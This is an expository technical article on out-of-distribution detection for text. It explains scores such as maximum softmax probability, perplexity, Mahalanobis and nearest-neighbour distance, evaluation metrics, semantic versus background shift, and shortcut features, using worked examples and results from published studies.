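# What out-of-distribution detectors for text rely on, and when their flags reflect shortcuts

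## How a detector decides that a text is unfamiliar

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection recognises inputs that differ from the kind of data a machine-learning model was built to handle. Models often do worse on such inputs but usually still return an answer, with no sign that anything went wrong. An OOD detector for text runs alongside the model and compares each incoming text with a collection of texts treated as normal. It scores how much the text differs from them and flags the text if the score is too high. The operator can then withhold the model's answer or pass the text to a person.

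*A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) set out standard tasks and a simple method, and a large literature followed, much of it on images. Some detectors for text now get near-perfect test results, but these are hard to interpret because the normal and unfamiliar texts in a test usually differ in several ways at once. If the normal texts are all long and the unfamiliar ones are all short, a detector that only counts words will pass the test.

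### The reference, the threshold and the flag

A model trained to write one-sentence summaries of news articles will still produce a sentence if someone gives it a recipe for lentil soup. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned a summarisation model on BBC News articles and then gave it articles from other publishers, Reddit stories, forum threads and chat dialogues. The model had trouble even with other news, and a common failure on CNN articles was the summary "All images are copyrighted".

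The texts that a detector treats as normal form its in-distribution (ID) reference, here the newspaper's own articles. Uppaal, Hu and Li (2023) point out in *Is Fine-tuning Needed?* that this reference is the dataset of the task at hand, not the data on which a language model was pretrained. The model under the summariser has very probably processed thousands of recipes in pretraining, but the soup recipe is still OOD for the newspaper, though it would be ID for a cookery site. Someone therefore has to choose the reference for each deployment, and the survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) leaves it to the application to define the distribution. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that only the training examples are unambiguously ID, so anyone who builds an OOD test set makes subjective choices about where normal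 ends.

The number that the detector computes is the score. Write it $A(x)$ for a text $x$, with larger values for less familiar texts. The flag is the verdict that follows from a threshold $\lambda$:

$$\text{flag } x \text{ as OOD if } A(x) > \lambda$$

Many papers use the opposite sign, so that a high score means "familiar", and a reader has to check which convention a formula uses. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (Sun, Ming and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual way to set $\lambda$, which is to choose it so that a high fraction of ID data, typically 95%, passes. The newspaper could do this without any recipes by scoring 1,000 held-out articles and putting the threshold just above the 950th lowest score. The detector will then flag about 5% of ordinary articles, but the procedure doesn't measure how many recipes it will flag.

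### Four common scores

**Maximum softmax probability (MSP)** needs a classifier. The summariser has no classes, so suppose the newspaper also has a model that sorts articles into politics, business and sport. For each text it returns three probabilities that add up to one, and the score uses the largest:

$$A_{\text{MSP}}(x) = -\max_{k}\, p(y=k \mid x)$$

The classifier might give an election report probabilities of 0.90, 0.06 and 0.04 for its three labels, and the soup recipe 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25. The recipe's lower maximum makes it the more anomalous text. MSP reflects only how strongly the classifier prefers one known label over the others. The classifier can't assign any probability to "none of these", so a recipe full of words like "beat" and "minutes" could get 0.95 for sport and pass as familiar. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, the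 average top probability was 91%. They defend MSP as a way to compare examples, because familiar, correctly classified examples tend to get higher values than misclassified or unfamiliar ones, even where the value is useless as a measure of confidence.

**Perplexity** needs a language model, which assigns a probability to each token (a word or piece of a word) given the tokens before it. For a text of $T$ tokens,

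$$\text{PPL}(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})\right)$$

Three tokens with probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 multiply to 1/64. The geometric mean is 1/4 and the perplexity is 4, as if the model had been choosing among four equally likely tokens at each step. Perplexity depends on how predictable every token is, whether or not the token matters to the task. The average over $T$ is there because the probability of a whole text shrinks with each added token. Arora, Huang and He (2021), in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, found the unaveraged probability highly sensitive to length. (They print the formula without the minus sign, which gives the reciprocal and so a score that is high for familiar texts.)

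Arora and colleagues compute perplexity on the incoming text, using a language model tuned on the ID reference, while Ren and colleagues compute it on the summary, using the summariser that wrote it. A bland summary sentence that has nothing to do with the recipe being summarised may well get a low perplexity by Ren and colleagues' method.

**Mahalanobis distance** works on embeddings, the vectors by which a model represents texts. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, compute the mean embedding $\mu_c$ of each class $c$ in the training data and one covariance matrix $\Sigma$ for all classes together. A new text with embedding $z$ gets its distance to the nearest class:

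$$A_{\text{Maha}}(x) = \min_{c}\,(z-\mu_c)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu_c)$$

The covariance rescales each direction by how much ID texts vary along it. If the variance is 4 in one direction and 1 in another, a text two units from the mean scores $2^2/4 = 1$ along the first direction and $2^2/1 = 4$ along the second. When there are no classes, one mean is enough. Ren and colleagues fit one distribution to the embeddings of the training articles and another to those of their reference summaries. The score depends on whatever the embedding encodes and on how the ID embeddings are spread overall. Uppaal and colleagues print the same expression without a minus sign, although their rule treats high scores as ID. Lee and colleagues include the minus sign, which makes the expression a confidence score.

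**k-nearest-neighbour (kNN) distance** drops the assumption of a regular cloud. Sun and colleagues scale all embeddings to length one, sort the ID embeddings by their distance from the new one, and take the distance to the $k$-th:

$$A_{\text{kNN}}(x) = \lVert z - z_{(k)}\rVert_2$$

Their reason was that the image embeddings they examined failed a statistical test for the bell-shaped distribution that the Mahalanobis score assumes. kNN distance uses the same embedding but depends only on the local neighbourhood. If the newspaper's archive includes a food column with sixty recipes, a new recipe may pass because its fiftieth neighbour is close, even if it is far from the mean of all articles. Sixty recipes would not be enough if $k$ were 200.

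### Measuring how well a score separates two sets

The most common measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a random OOD text gets a more anomalous score than a random ID text, and for small sets one can count it by hand. Say three news articles have perplexities of 12, 18 and 25, the soup recipe has 15 and a chat transcript has 40. There are $3 \times 2 = 6$ pairs of one ID and one OOD text. The recipe outscores one article (12) and loses to two. The transcript outscores all three. That makes four wins out of six:

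$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1+3}{6} \approx 0.67$$

A tie counts as half a win. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect separation, and a value below 0.5 means the ranking is reversed. In the experiments of Ren and colleagues, the perplexity of the output scored only 0.424 on articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, because the BBC-tuned model found its summaries of these unfamiliar articles more predictable, more often than not, than its summaries of BBC articles. The same score reached 0.851 on chat dialogues. The Mahalanobis distance of the input did better on both, at 0.651 and 0.995. An AUROC therefore depends on the pair of datasets as well as on the detector.

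AUROC needs no threshold, and swapping which of the two sets counts as positive does not change it if the sign of the score is also flipped, as Hendrycks and Gimpel note. FPR95, the false positive rate at a threshold that catches 95% of the positive class, does depend on which set is positive, and papers differ on this. Uppaal and colleagues count ID texts as positive, so their FPR95 is the share of OOD texts accepted as ID when 95% of ID texts are accepted. *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Detection in NLP* (Lang, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) describes counting ID texts as positive as the usual practice. Safety papers tend to count harmful texts as positive. In *Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026), FPR95 is the share of safe prompts that the filter wrongly flags when it catches 95% of harmful ones. Arora and colleagues use a similar measure called FAR95, which is the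 share of ID texts wrongly flagged when 95% of OOD texts are caught.

The same scores can give very different FPR95 values depending on which class counts as positive. Suppose a detector scores twenty ID articles and twenty OOD recipes. Four articles score below 12, fifteen score between 13 and 29, and one scores 90. Fourteen recipes score above 40, and the other six score 10, 12, 14, 16, 18 and 20. If ID is the positive class, nineteen articles must pass, which puts the threshold at 30. Six recipes also pass, so FPR95 is 30%. If OOD is the positive class, the detector must flag nineteen recipes, which means flagging every text that scores 12 or more. That includes sixteen of the twenty articles, so FPR95 is 80%. Neither FPR95 nor AUROC reflects how rare OOD texts are in actual use.

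### Semantic and background shift

A recipe differs from a news article in subject, and also in layout, grammar and typical length. Arora and colleagues sort such differences by their relation to the label a classifier has to predict. They assume that the representation of a text splits into two independent parts, semantic features $\phi_s(x)$, whose distribution changes with the label, and background features $\phi_b(x)$, whose distribution does not. A *semantic shift* is a change in the semantic features. In their example, a flight-booking assistant receives a request for meal vouchers, a category it has no label for. A *background shift* is a change in the background features, such as a move from film reviews to book reviews, where "beautifully" still signals praise but "book" replaces "movie". Real shifts often mix the two, and Arora and colleagues classify each case by whichever dominates.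 The soup recipe is a mixed case for the newspaper's classifier because no desk is correct for it and its style is also unfamiliar. An election report from another paper would be mostly a background shift.

The split explains why MSP and perplexity behave differently. By Bayes' rule and the assumption of independence,

$$p(y \mid x) \;\propto\; p(\phi_s(x)\mid y)\; p(\phi_b(x)\mid y)\; p(y)$$

The middle factor is the same for every label, so it cancels when the probabilities are scaled to add up to one. An ideal classifier's confidence therefore depends only on semantic features, and MSP computed from it cannot detect a shift in background features alone. A trained classifier, however, may well rely on background features that happened to go with a label in its training data. Perplexity estimates how likely the whole text is, so it depends on both semantic and background features. Arora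 and colleagues tested these predictions on fourteen pairs of datasets.

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) dispute that classifiers are the right tool for detecting semantic shift, which is the aim of most research according to *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*. Training rewards a classifier only for learning what separates the classes it was given. They trained an image model on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and tested it on dogs. Training had not required the model to tell dogs from cats, their embeddings overlapped, and the Mahalanobis score reached an AUROC of 0.537. In their account, distance scores measure whether an input's features lie far from those seen in training, and confidence scores measure whether the model is uncertain which known label to assign. Either can be true of an input from the training distribution,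 or false of an input from another distribution.

In a second experiment in the same paper, Li and colleagues restricted the Mahalanobis score to the embedding directions that best separated ID images from one particular OOD set. AUROC rose by more than ten percentage points on average, but in the example they show, the directions that helped with one OOD set made detection of others worse. So a detector can do well on a given test because it weights the features that matter in that test, and its designers cannot know in advance which features will distinguish the next unfamiliar input. The experiments used images, but the argument does not depend on anything specific to images.

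### Three readings of a flag, and what makes a feature a shortcut

When the detector flags the soup recipe, the newspaper might conclude that the text differs from its articles, that the summariser will do badly on it, or that the text is harmful. Evidence for one of these claims is not necessarily evidence for another.

The claim of difference is the weakest, and the only one that the score addresses directly. Guérin and colleagues think it is also the wrong one to care about for a safety monitor. They define the scope of a model $f$ as the set of inputs on which its answer agrees with the correct answer $\Omega(x)$:

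$$\mathcal{D}_f = \{x : f(x) = \Omega(x)\}$$

Under out-of-model-scope detection, a monitor should reject the inputs that the model gets wrong. This differs from OOD detection when the model handles unfamiliar inputs correctly or makes errors on familiar ones. An image classifier tested on artificially brightened photographs illustrates the first case. Its accuracy was 93.7% on the originals and fell to 80.4%, 55.2% and 37.9% as brightness increased. At the first increase, the images have plainly changed, but a monitor that rejected all of them would discard about four correct answers for each error it prevented. This problem does not arise for inputs from a class the model does not know, because every answer it can give is wrong.

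Text classifiers can also remain accurate on data that differs from their training data. Arora and colleagues trained a classifier to tell positive from negative film reviews and tested it on Yelp reviews of businesses. Perplexity separated the two sources with an AUROC of 0.987, yet the classifier was slightly more accurate on the Yelp reviews (94.4%) than on the film reviews (93.8%). A detector that flagged a Yelp review would correctly identify it as different, but the flag would be no reason to expect the classifier to get it wrong.

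Guérin and colleagues recommend measuring errors directly, since labelled data make this easy. That seems right for classification. It is harder for the summariser, because a summary has no single correct version, and Ren and colleagues had to pay people to rate summaries from 1 to 5. They compared the ratings with their scores by Kendall's $\tau$, a rank correlation that is 1 for identical orderings and near 0 for unrelated ones. Perplexity had a modest correlation with quality on BBC articles (0.256) and almost none on chat dialogues (0.068). A distance score on the summaries, a Mahalanobis variant corrected for distance to general web text, had a correlation of only 0.053 within the BBC articles, but 0.385 when the raters' samples from all four datasets were pooled. This is probably because the distance score tracks which dataset an article came from, and the model does worse on some datasets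 than on others. The score can therefore help a newspaper decide whether to summarise recipes at all, but it is little help in finding the bad summaries among the newspaper's own articles.

Calling an unfamiliar text harmful requires still more support. Ganguly and colleagues model about 40,000 safe prompts, use no harmful ones, and treat any significant deviation as a potential threat. Their definition of harmful prompts includes adversarial prompts, toxic content and "off-topic queries", so a recipe sent to a news service would be grouped with an attack. They argue that adversarial prompts must depart from natural language to work, which is plausible for gibberish optimised by an attacker but less so for a dangerous request in ordinary prose. Harmless texts can also be unusual. In their tests, the harmful and safe prompts come from different groups of datasets, so a high AUROC alone cannot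 show whether the filter detected harm or differences between the datasets. They also report fewer wrongful refusals on OR-Bench, a benchmark designed to test for that error, which addresses the concern more directly.

A *shortcut* is a feature that separates ID from OOD texts in a test but is not the property the detector is supposed to detect. Whether a feature is a shortcut depends on what the detector is claimed to detect. Quantities such as "200 g" and "two tablespoons" distinguish recipes from news very well. They are a legitimate signal if the newspaper only wants to know whether a text is unlike its articles. If it wants to know whether the summary will be poor, they are a shortcut unless texts containing them do get poor summaries. If it wants to catch harmful texts, they are a shortcut. A bag-of-words baseline, a simple classifier that receives the words in each text but not their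 order, gives a rough check on how much of a detector's performance vocabulary alone could explain. Arora and colleagues trained one on labelled ID and OOD examples, and it reached an AUROC of 0.998 on the film and Yelp reviews. A detector can therefore do very well on that pair without representing what a review is about.

Word overlap can also be misleading about where a text comes from while correctly indicating that the model will handle it well. Ren and colleagues ran a second set of experiments with an English–French translation model, and one of their OOD sets consisted of legal texts. None of their scores detected this set, with AUROCs ranging from 0.355 to 0.511. They found that 48.8% of the distinct words in the legal texts also occurred in the training data, the highest rate of any OOD set, and they suggest that this surface similarity contributed to the result. The legal texts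 also got the best translations of all the OOD sets.

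## Perplexity and classifier confidence compared on fourteen dataset pairs

If classifiers respond only to semantic features and language models respond to all features, each kind of detector should fail on a different kind of text. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* tested this on fourteen pairs of English datasets, with one dataset in each pair as the ID reference and the other as OOD. Arora and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa, a pretrained text encoder, to classify the ID texts and used its MSP as one score. They fine-tuned GPT-2, a language model, on the same texts and used its perplexity as the other. Neither model was trained on OOD examples.

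Two of the pairs are semantic shifts, where the classifier learns some of a dataset's classes and the OOD texts come from the rest. One uses HuffPost headlines sorted by topic (the News pair), and the other uses DBPedia, which sorts Wikipedia entries into classes such as companies and films. The other twelve pairs are background shifts, where the task stays the same and the source changes. Six are drawn from three sets of reviews with positive or negative labels: SST-2 (single sentences from film reviews), IMDB (whole film reviews) and Yelp (reviews of businesses). The last six are drawn from SNLI, MNLI and RTE, three datasets for natural language inference, where the classifier decides whether one passage (the hypothesis) follows from another (the premise).

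### Why the two scores should fail in different places

Background features drop out of an ideal classifier's $p(y \mid x)$, but nothing drops out of $p(x)$. If the semantic and background features are independent, the log probability of a text is a sum of two terms:

$$\log p(x) = \log p(\phi_s(x)) + \log p(\phi_b(x))$$

A fall in either term makes the text less probable, so perplexity can in principle detect both kinds of shift. But a change of topic may affect only a few tokens, while a change of style affects nearly all of them. Suppose a language model gives each token of an ordinary ten-token headline a probability of 1/32, for a perplexity of 32. A headline on an unseen topic might contain two tokens that are eight times less likely, which raises the perplexity to about 49. A headline from a different kind of publication might have every token four times less likely, which raises it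 to 128. If the perplexity of ordinary headlines ranges from 15 to 100, only the headline from the different publication falls outside that range.

### Results on the fourteen pairs

On the News pair, MSP reached an AUROC of 0.789 and perplexity 0.602. With SST-2 as the reference and IMDB as OOD, perplexity reached 0.979 and MSP 0.662. The other pairs mostly followed the same pattern. One exception was MNLI as the reference with RTE as OOD, a background shift on which MSP did better. MNLI already covers many genres, including fiction and transcribed conversation, so RTE's style may not raise perplexity much.

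DBPedia was a partial exception, because MSP had the better AUROC but perplexity had the better FAR95, the share of ID texts wrongly flagged when the threshold catches 95% of OOD texts. FAR95 depends heavily on the OOD texts that are hardest to catch. The classifier may have been unsure about most unseen classes but confident about one of them, which could produce a good AUROC and a poor FAR95. An operator who has to catch nearly all unfamiliar texts might therefore choose perplexity even for a semantic shift.

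Two pairs are weak support for a general claim about semantic shift. Baran, Baran and colleagues (2023), in *Classical Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Benchmark in Text Classification Tasks*, later used the same split into semantic and background shifts to test eight detectors, not including perplexity, on RoBERTa classifiers. On their version of the News pair, with seven topics as ID and ten as OOD, MSP scored 0.742 and k-nearest-neighbour distance 0.801. They also trained each of several classifiers on forum posts about one subject (computing, politics or sport) and tested it on posts about the other two, where MSP scored between 0.898 and 0.957. MSP probably scored lower on News because the topics are closer. Headlines about different areas of public life share many words, while posts about graphics cards and posts about baseball share few.

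The two studies disagree more on background shift. For SST-2 against IMDB, Baran and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.832 for MSP, 17 points above the earlier value. Their five training runs had a standard deviation of 1.4 points, so random variation in training is unlikely to explain the gap. Differences in data preparation or classifier training are more plausible causes. An ideal classifier should score about 0.5 on a pure background shift. Both results are well above that, so either the shift also changes how clearly the reviews express an opinion or the classifiers are sensitive to background features.

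### How much vocabulary alone can separate

Arora and colleagues trained their bag-of-words classifier on 80% of the test data. They call it an oracle because a deployed detector never has labels showing which texts are OOD. Its AUROC was between 0.967 and 1.00 on all the background pairs, so vocabulary alone is enough to separate them. Perplexity may use more than vocabulary, but its AUROC of 0.979 on SST-2 and IMDB is no evidence of that. A detector could also do very well on this pair by counting words, because in the versions that Baran and colleagues used, SST-2 texts average fewer than ten words and IMDB reviews average 231.

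On the News pair, the oracle scored only 0.720, below MSP, which had no OOD labels. The oracle is therefore not an upper limit on what a detector can achieve. A headline of about ten words gives a bag-of-words model little information, whereas RoBERTa could learn what the topics have in common from its pretraining and many labelled headlines. This makes the News result better evidence that a detector responds to topic than any of the near-perfect scores on background pairs.

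MSP can separate topics even when the text is incoherent. Baran and colleagues built fake headlines by drawing words at random from all the headlines in a topic, keeping the original lengths. When the words came from ID topics, MSP had an AUROC of 0.590 against real ID headlines, and the best of the eight detectors reached 0.676. When the words came from OOD topics, MSP reached 0.805, higher than for real headlines on those topics. They conclude that the classifiers still tend to behave like bag-of-words models. For a newspaper, a jumble of words from its politics pages would pass as a politics article. The derivation above predicts this, because word order carries little information about topic and so counts as a background feature for a topic classifier. Perplexity would probably catch the jumble, since the probability of each token depends on the tokens before it.

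Perplexity has the opposite problem when the source changes but the classifier still works. The classifier trained on SST-2 labelled 94.4% of the Yelp reviews correctly, so withholding all its answers on them would lose about seventeen correct answers for each error avoided.

### Why repetition makes a text look familiar

Researchers have built challenge sets to expose the weaknesses of inference classifiers, often by making small changes to ordinary examples. Arora and colleagues took MNLI as the ID reference and measured whether perplexity detected several of these sets:

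| Challenge set | How its examples differ from ordinary ones | AUROC of perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| HANS | Sentences built from templates, with a hypothesis that reuses words from the premise | 0.983 |
| Length Mismatch | A premise padded with the phrase "and true is true", several times over | 0.196 |
| Antonym | A hypothesis that copies the premise but swaps one word for its opposite | 0.045 |

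On the Antonym set, the perplexity ranking is almost completely reversed. An Antonym example gets a lower perplexity than an ordinary MNLI example about 95% of the time.

Arora and colleagues attribute this to repetition. A language model predicts each token from the text so far, and a phrase that has just occurred is a good guide to what comes next. Take a premise of eight tokens with a probability of 1/32 each. If an unrelated hypothesis of the same length has equally likely tokens, the perplexity of the whole text is 32. Now let the hypothesis copy the premise with one word changed. The seven copied tokens might have a probability of 1/2 each, and the changed word, which goes against the pattern, only 1/1024. The perplexity of the sixteen tokens is then

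$$\left(32^{8}\times 2^{7}\times 1024\right)^{1/16}\approx 11.8$$

The changed word reverses the meaning and is the least likely token in the text, but it is only one term in the average, and the seven easy tokens outweigh it. Padding has a similar effect. The first "and true is true" may be improbable, but each further copy is easier to predict and lowers the average. If a newspaper relied on perplexity, an article pasted in twice by mistake would probably look more familiar than the article on its own.

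HANS hypotheses also reuse the words of their premises, so repetition can't be the only influence on the score. The template sentences are short and combine people and actions almost arbitrarily, which probably raises their perplexity enough to outweigh the effect of repetition. Reversing the sign of the score would raise the AUROC on Antonym to 0.955 but lower it on HANS to 0.017. A detector could flag both unusually high and unusually low perplexity, but it would then also flag harmless repetitive texts, such as contracts and song lyrics. Classifier confidence is not a dependable substitute either. Arora and colleagues found that it and perplexity both generally fail on challenge data.

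### The argument that classifiers answer the wrong question

Li and colleagues argue that the problem with classifier-based detectors is not weak scores or poor benchmarks.

The comparison starts by defining a detector's purpose as estimating $p(\text{OOD} \mid x)$, the probability that an input came from a different distribution. This definition is hard to dispute, although an operator who mainly wants to avoid errors needs a different quantity.

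They then turn to unseen classes, whose distinguishing features a classifier may never learn, as with the dogs and cats. To measure how often this happens, they trained a linear classifier on the embeddings of ID and OOD images, labeled as such. They treat the remaining errors as irreducible for any score computed from those embeddings. In a hard test with ImageNet photographs, these errors exceeded 5% even for a very large model pretrained on internet-scale data. "Irreducible" is a little strong, since a non-linear classifier might separate the embeddings better. On headlines, another method beat the bag-of-words oracle, even though the oracle was trained with OOD labels.

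Their next premise is that uncertainty about the label differs from uncertainty about the distribution. A photograph that shows several objects may make a classifier uncertain which label to assign, even though the photograph comes from the training distribution. In Li and colleagues' tests, confidence scores separated such photographs from OOD images with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Classifiers also labelled pictures of striped textures, which belong to none of the known classes, so confidently that detection was close to chance. Li and colleagues conclude that supervised classifiers are misspecified for OOD detection and that better scoring rules won't fix this.

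Their evidence from text is thinner. They took a version of BART (another pretrained language model) trained on MNLI and measured how many OOD texts pass at a threshold that accepts 95% of ID texts. With MSP, 95.6% of SNLI examples passed, which is no better than the 95% that random scores would let through. For QNLI, which comes from questions about Wikipedia passages, 82.6% passed. (The body of the paper puts the QNLI values above 92%, but its table has them between 82.6% and 88.4%.) SNLI, however, uses the same three labels as MNLI and differs mainly in that its sentences come from image captions. It is one of the background shifts on which Arora and colleagues expect MSP to do badly. If BART labels the captions correctly, its confidence is justified. The SNLI result supports the distinction between the two kinds of uncertainty, but it doesn't test the claim about unseen classes.

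The News pair does test that claim, and the classifier scored better on it. An AUROC of 0.789 makes it unlikely that a classifier has no useful information about unseen topics. Li and colleagues accept that these methods sometimes get reasonable results on benchmarks, and their argument is compatible with this result. MSP works when the classifier happens to have low confidence on a new topic, and fails when the topic resembles a known one. When an in-distribution headline is paired at random with an OOD headline from the News data, the OOD headline still gets the higher confidence about one time in five, and nothing in the training objective limits how often that happens with the next unseen topic. There is good evidence from both text and images that good results on one set of unseen classes don't guarantee good results on another. The stronger conclusion that the whole approach is a mistake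 would lead an operator to discard a score that did better on the News pair than perplexity or a word classifier trained with OOD labels.

Pretraining complicates the comparison. In a test with images, Li and colleagues found that detection improved sharply when the pretraining data included the classes later used as OOD. RoBERTa's pretraining text probably covered most of the subjects in the held-back headlines, so some of the 0.789 may reflect what the encoder learned before it was fine-tuned to classify news. Fine-tuning can also change how much of that knowledge a distance score can use.

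One might give up classifiers and model the reference directly, as perplexity does. The conference version of the paper, *Position* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025), aims its criticism at supervised classifiers, and the extended version also covers models that estimate $p(x)$. By Bayes' rule,

$$p(\text{OOD} \mid x) \;\propto\; \frac{p(x \mid \text{OOD})}{p(x)}$$

where $p(x)$ is the probability under the ID distribution. A model of the ID texts supplies only the denominator. Li and colleagues illustrate the problem with numbers on a line. ID values follow a bell curve centred on 0 and OOD values one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the ID values treats 2 and −2 as equally improbable, although 2 is far more likely to be OOD. Its AUROC works out at about 0.86. A badly wrong model, whose curve sits far to the left of all the data, simply treats larger numbers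 as less probable and reaches 0.92. So a more accurate model of the reference can be a worse detector. The Antonym set is an example from text. Its examples are probable under a language model tuned on MNLI, but they would be far more probable under a model of the procedure that generated them.

Estimating the numerator requires OOD examples, and the results depend on which examples are used. Li and colleagues trained an image classifier on keyboards and porcupines, with an additional "unseen" class made up of cups and skyscrapers. It correctly put bottles and cans in the "unseen" class but failed on hamsters and mice, which are closer to the known classes. Among the detectors for text, only the bag-of-words oracle had OOD examples. It was trained and tested on the same OOD source, which are the best possible conditions for a detector, so its near-perfect scores don't show how well it would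 do on a source it had not learned from.

### When training data tie the background to the label

The prediction that confidence does not depend on background features assumes that those features are equally common under every label, which is often untrue of real training data. In *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Ming, Yin and Li (2021) trained image classifiers to tell waterbirds from landbirds and varied how often the background matched the bird, with waterbirds on water and landbirds on land. They then tested the classifiers on pictures of land and water with no birds.

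Bayes' rule shows what to expect. Suppose the two classes are equally common and a picture contains no information about a bird. If 50% of waterbirds and 50% of landbirds appear on water, a water background favours neither label and an ideal classifier is undecided. If the figures are 90% and 10%, the background alone justifies a 90% probability of "waterbird". The classifier has learned a real regularity in its training data, but a detector that reads its confidence as familiarity will accept an empty lake. The measured results, averaged over four training runs, moved in the expected direction:

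| Training birds on a matching background | "Waterbird" probability from water alone (calculated) | AUROC on pictures without birds | Pictures without birds accepted as ID |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.885 | 59.9% |
| 70% | 0.7 | 0.810 | 74.2% |
| 90% | 0.9 | 0.798 | 74.4% |

The last column is FPR95 with ID images as the positive class. These results use the energy score, which, like MSP, is computed from the classifier's outputs. The acceptance rates vary between runs by about 12 to 13 points, so the rise of 14.5 points is not much larger than the noise. Nearly all of the rise occurs between 50% and 70%. Pictures without birds were also hard to detect when the background carried no information about the label. The result was clearer in a simpler test with handwritten digits on coloured backgrounds, where the share of unfamiliar digits accepted rose from 5.4% to 13.5% and then to 30.5%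 as the link between colour and digit grew stronger.

The labels the classifiers chose are more direct evidence of what went wrong. On average, the classifiers labelled 93.9% of the water pictures without birds as "waterbird". In another experiment, Ming and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise grey hair, using portraits in which most grey-haired people were men. It then classified 86.5% of bald men as grey-haired.

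Ming and colleagues also prove that, in a simplified model, the background can produce any level of confidence. The model has two classes and a single number $s$ for how strongly the background points to one of them. For an input with no features of either class, and with equally common classes, the probability of the favoured class is

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-2\beta s}}$$

where $\beta$ is a positive constant that reflects how informative the background was in training. At $s = 0$ the classifier is undecided, and at $s = 2.3/\beta$ it is 99% confident. The theorem establishes that such inputs can exist. It doesn't say how common they are, which is why the experiments are needed.

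Mahalanobis distance greatly reduced errors on unrelated images but helped little on images that shared a background with the training data. With 70% of birds on a matching background, MSP accepted 47.5% of unrelated images, such as house numbers and indoor scenes, while Mahalanobis distance accepted only 0.8%. For the pictures of land and water, which shared the training backgrounds, MSP accepted 74.7% and Mahalanobis distance accepted 69.4%. An average over only unrelated test sets would therefore make the distance score look almost perfect. Similarly, testing the newspaper's detector only on legal contracts and chat transcripts would not reveal that it can accept a recipe as sport.

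## Likelihood ratios that cancel general features of language

Perplexity can work as a detector only if a model of the reference texts gives unfamiliar texts a lower probability than familiar ones. Generative models of images sometimes do the opposite. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained the model Glow on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and tested it on photographs of house numbers. New CIFAR-10 photographs averaged 3.464 bits per dimension and the house numbers 2.389, where a lower figure means a more probable image. Each image has 3,072 colour values, so the average gap was about 3,300 bits per image in favour of the unfamiliar set.

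Two other types of generative model behaved the same way, and averaging the likelihoods of five separately trained Glow models made almost no difference. However, a model trained on house numbers did not give the animals and vehicles a higher likelihood.

### Why the most probable input can be an unusual one

Nalisnick and colleagues attribute the result to simple pixel statistics. The two sets have similar average colour values, but the house-number images vary less around those averages, so they lie in the middle of the region the model covers.

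A bell curve in many dimensions has the same property. Suppose it describes 1,000 independent numbers, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. An input's log density is then a constant minus half the sum of its squared values. For a typical draw that sum is about 1,000, give or take 45, so an input of all zeros has a log density about 500 nats higher (a nat is the unit of a natural logarithm). Yet the distribution almost never produces an input close to all zeros. The image models likewise gave their highest likelihoods to images of a single colour, at 0.589 bits per dimension for the model trained on CIFAR-10. Highly repetitive text is probably the closest equivalent in language, since repetition lowers perplexity.

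The paper's mathematical argument is an approximation and covers only a restricted version of Glow. Nalisnick and colleagues conclude that likelihood alone can't identify data similar to the training set, but they don't conclude that the models are defective.

### Raw likelihood and the length of a text

Text adds a problem that images of a fixed size don't have, because its log probability falls with nearly every added token. Take ten tokens from a recipe that average −3 nats each under the newspaper's language model, and forty tokens from a news article that average −2:

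$$10 \times (-3) = -30 \qquad\qquad 40 \times (-2) = -80$$

The article is more predictable per token, with a perplexity of about 7, compared with 20 for the recipe. Its total likelihood is still much lower, so raw likelihood ranks the article as more unusual.

In an appendix to *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, Arora and colleagues scored texts by this unaveraged sum, with full IMDB film reviews as the reference and short SST-2 sentences as OOD. The AUROC was close to 0, whereas perplexity reached 0.969 on the same pair. They suspect the difference in text length caused the low score, which is plausible because an unaveraged sum depends on the number of tokens.

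*Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) reports the effect in much larger language models. The reference dataset was 20 Newsgroups, a collection of online discussion posts. With the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, raw likelihood had an AUROC of 0.008 against SST-2 and 0.063 against RTE, whose texts are both much shorter. Against the long IMDB reviews, the AUROC was 0.755.

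Dividing by the number of tokens removes most of the effect of length, but not other influences on predictability, such as repetition or plain wording, that have little to do with the reference.

### How a ratio removes what two models share

A second model can estimate how predictable a text is in general, and a detector can subtract that estimate from its score. Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019) assume in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection* that an input $x$ consists of a background part $x_B$, which follows the general statistics of the data, and a semantic part $x_S$, which carries patterns specific to the reference. If the two parts are independent, the likelihood is the product of $p(x_B)$ and $p(x_S)$. Arora and colleagues later adapted this split.

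Let $p_\theta$ be a model trained on the reference and $p_{\theta_0}$ a background model that captures only the general statistics. The log of their ratio is

$$\log\frac{p_\theta(x)}{p_{\theta_0}(x)} = \log\frac{p_\theta(x_B)}{p_{\theta_0}(x_B)} + \log\frac{p_\theta(x_S)}{p_{\theta_0}(x_S)}$$

If both models capture the background equally well, the first term is close to zero and only the semantic term remains. High values then indicate a familiar input. The method also assumes that the reference model assigns more probability to the reference's own patterns than the background model does. Otherwise the remaining term would not distinguish familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones.

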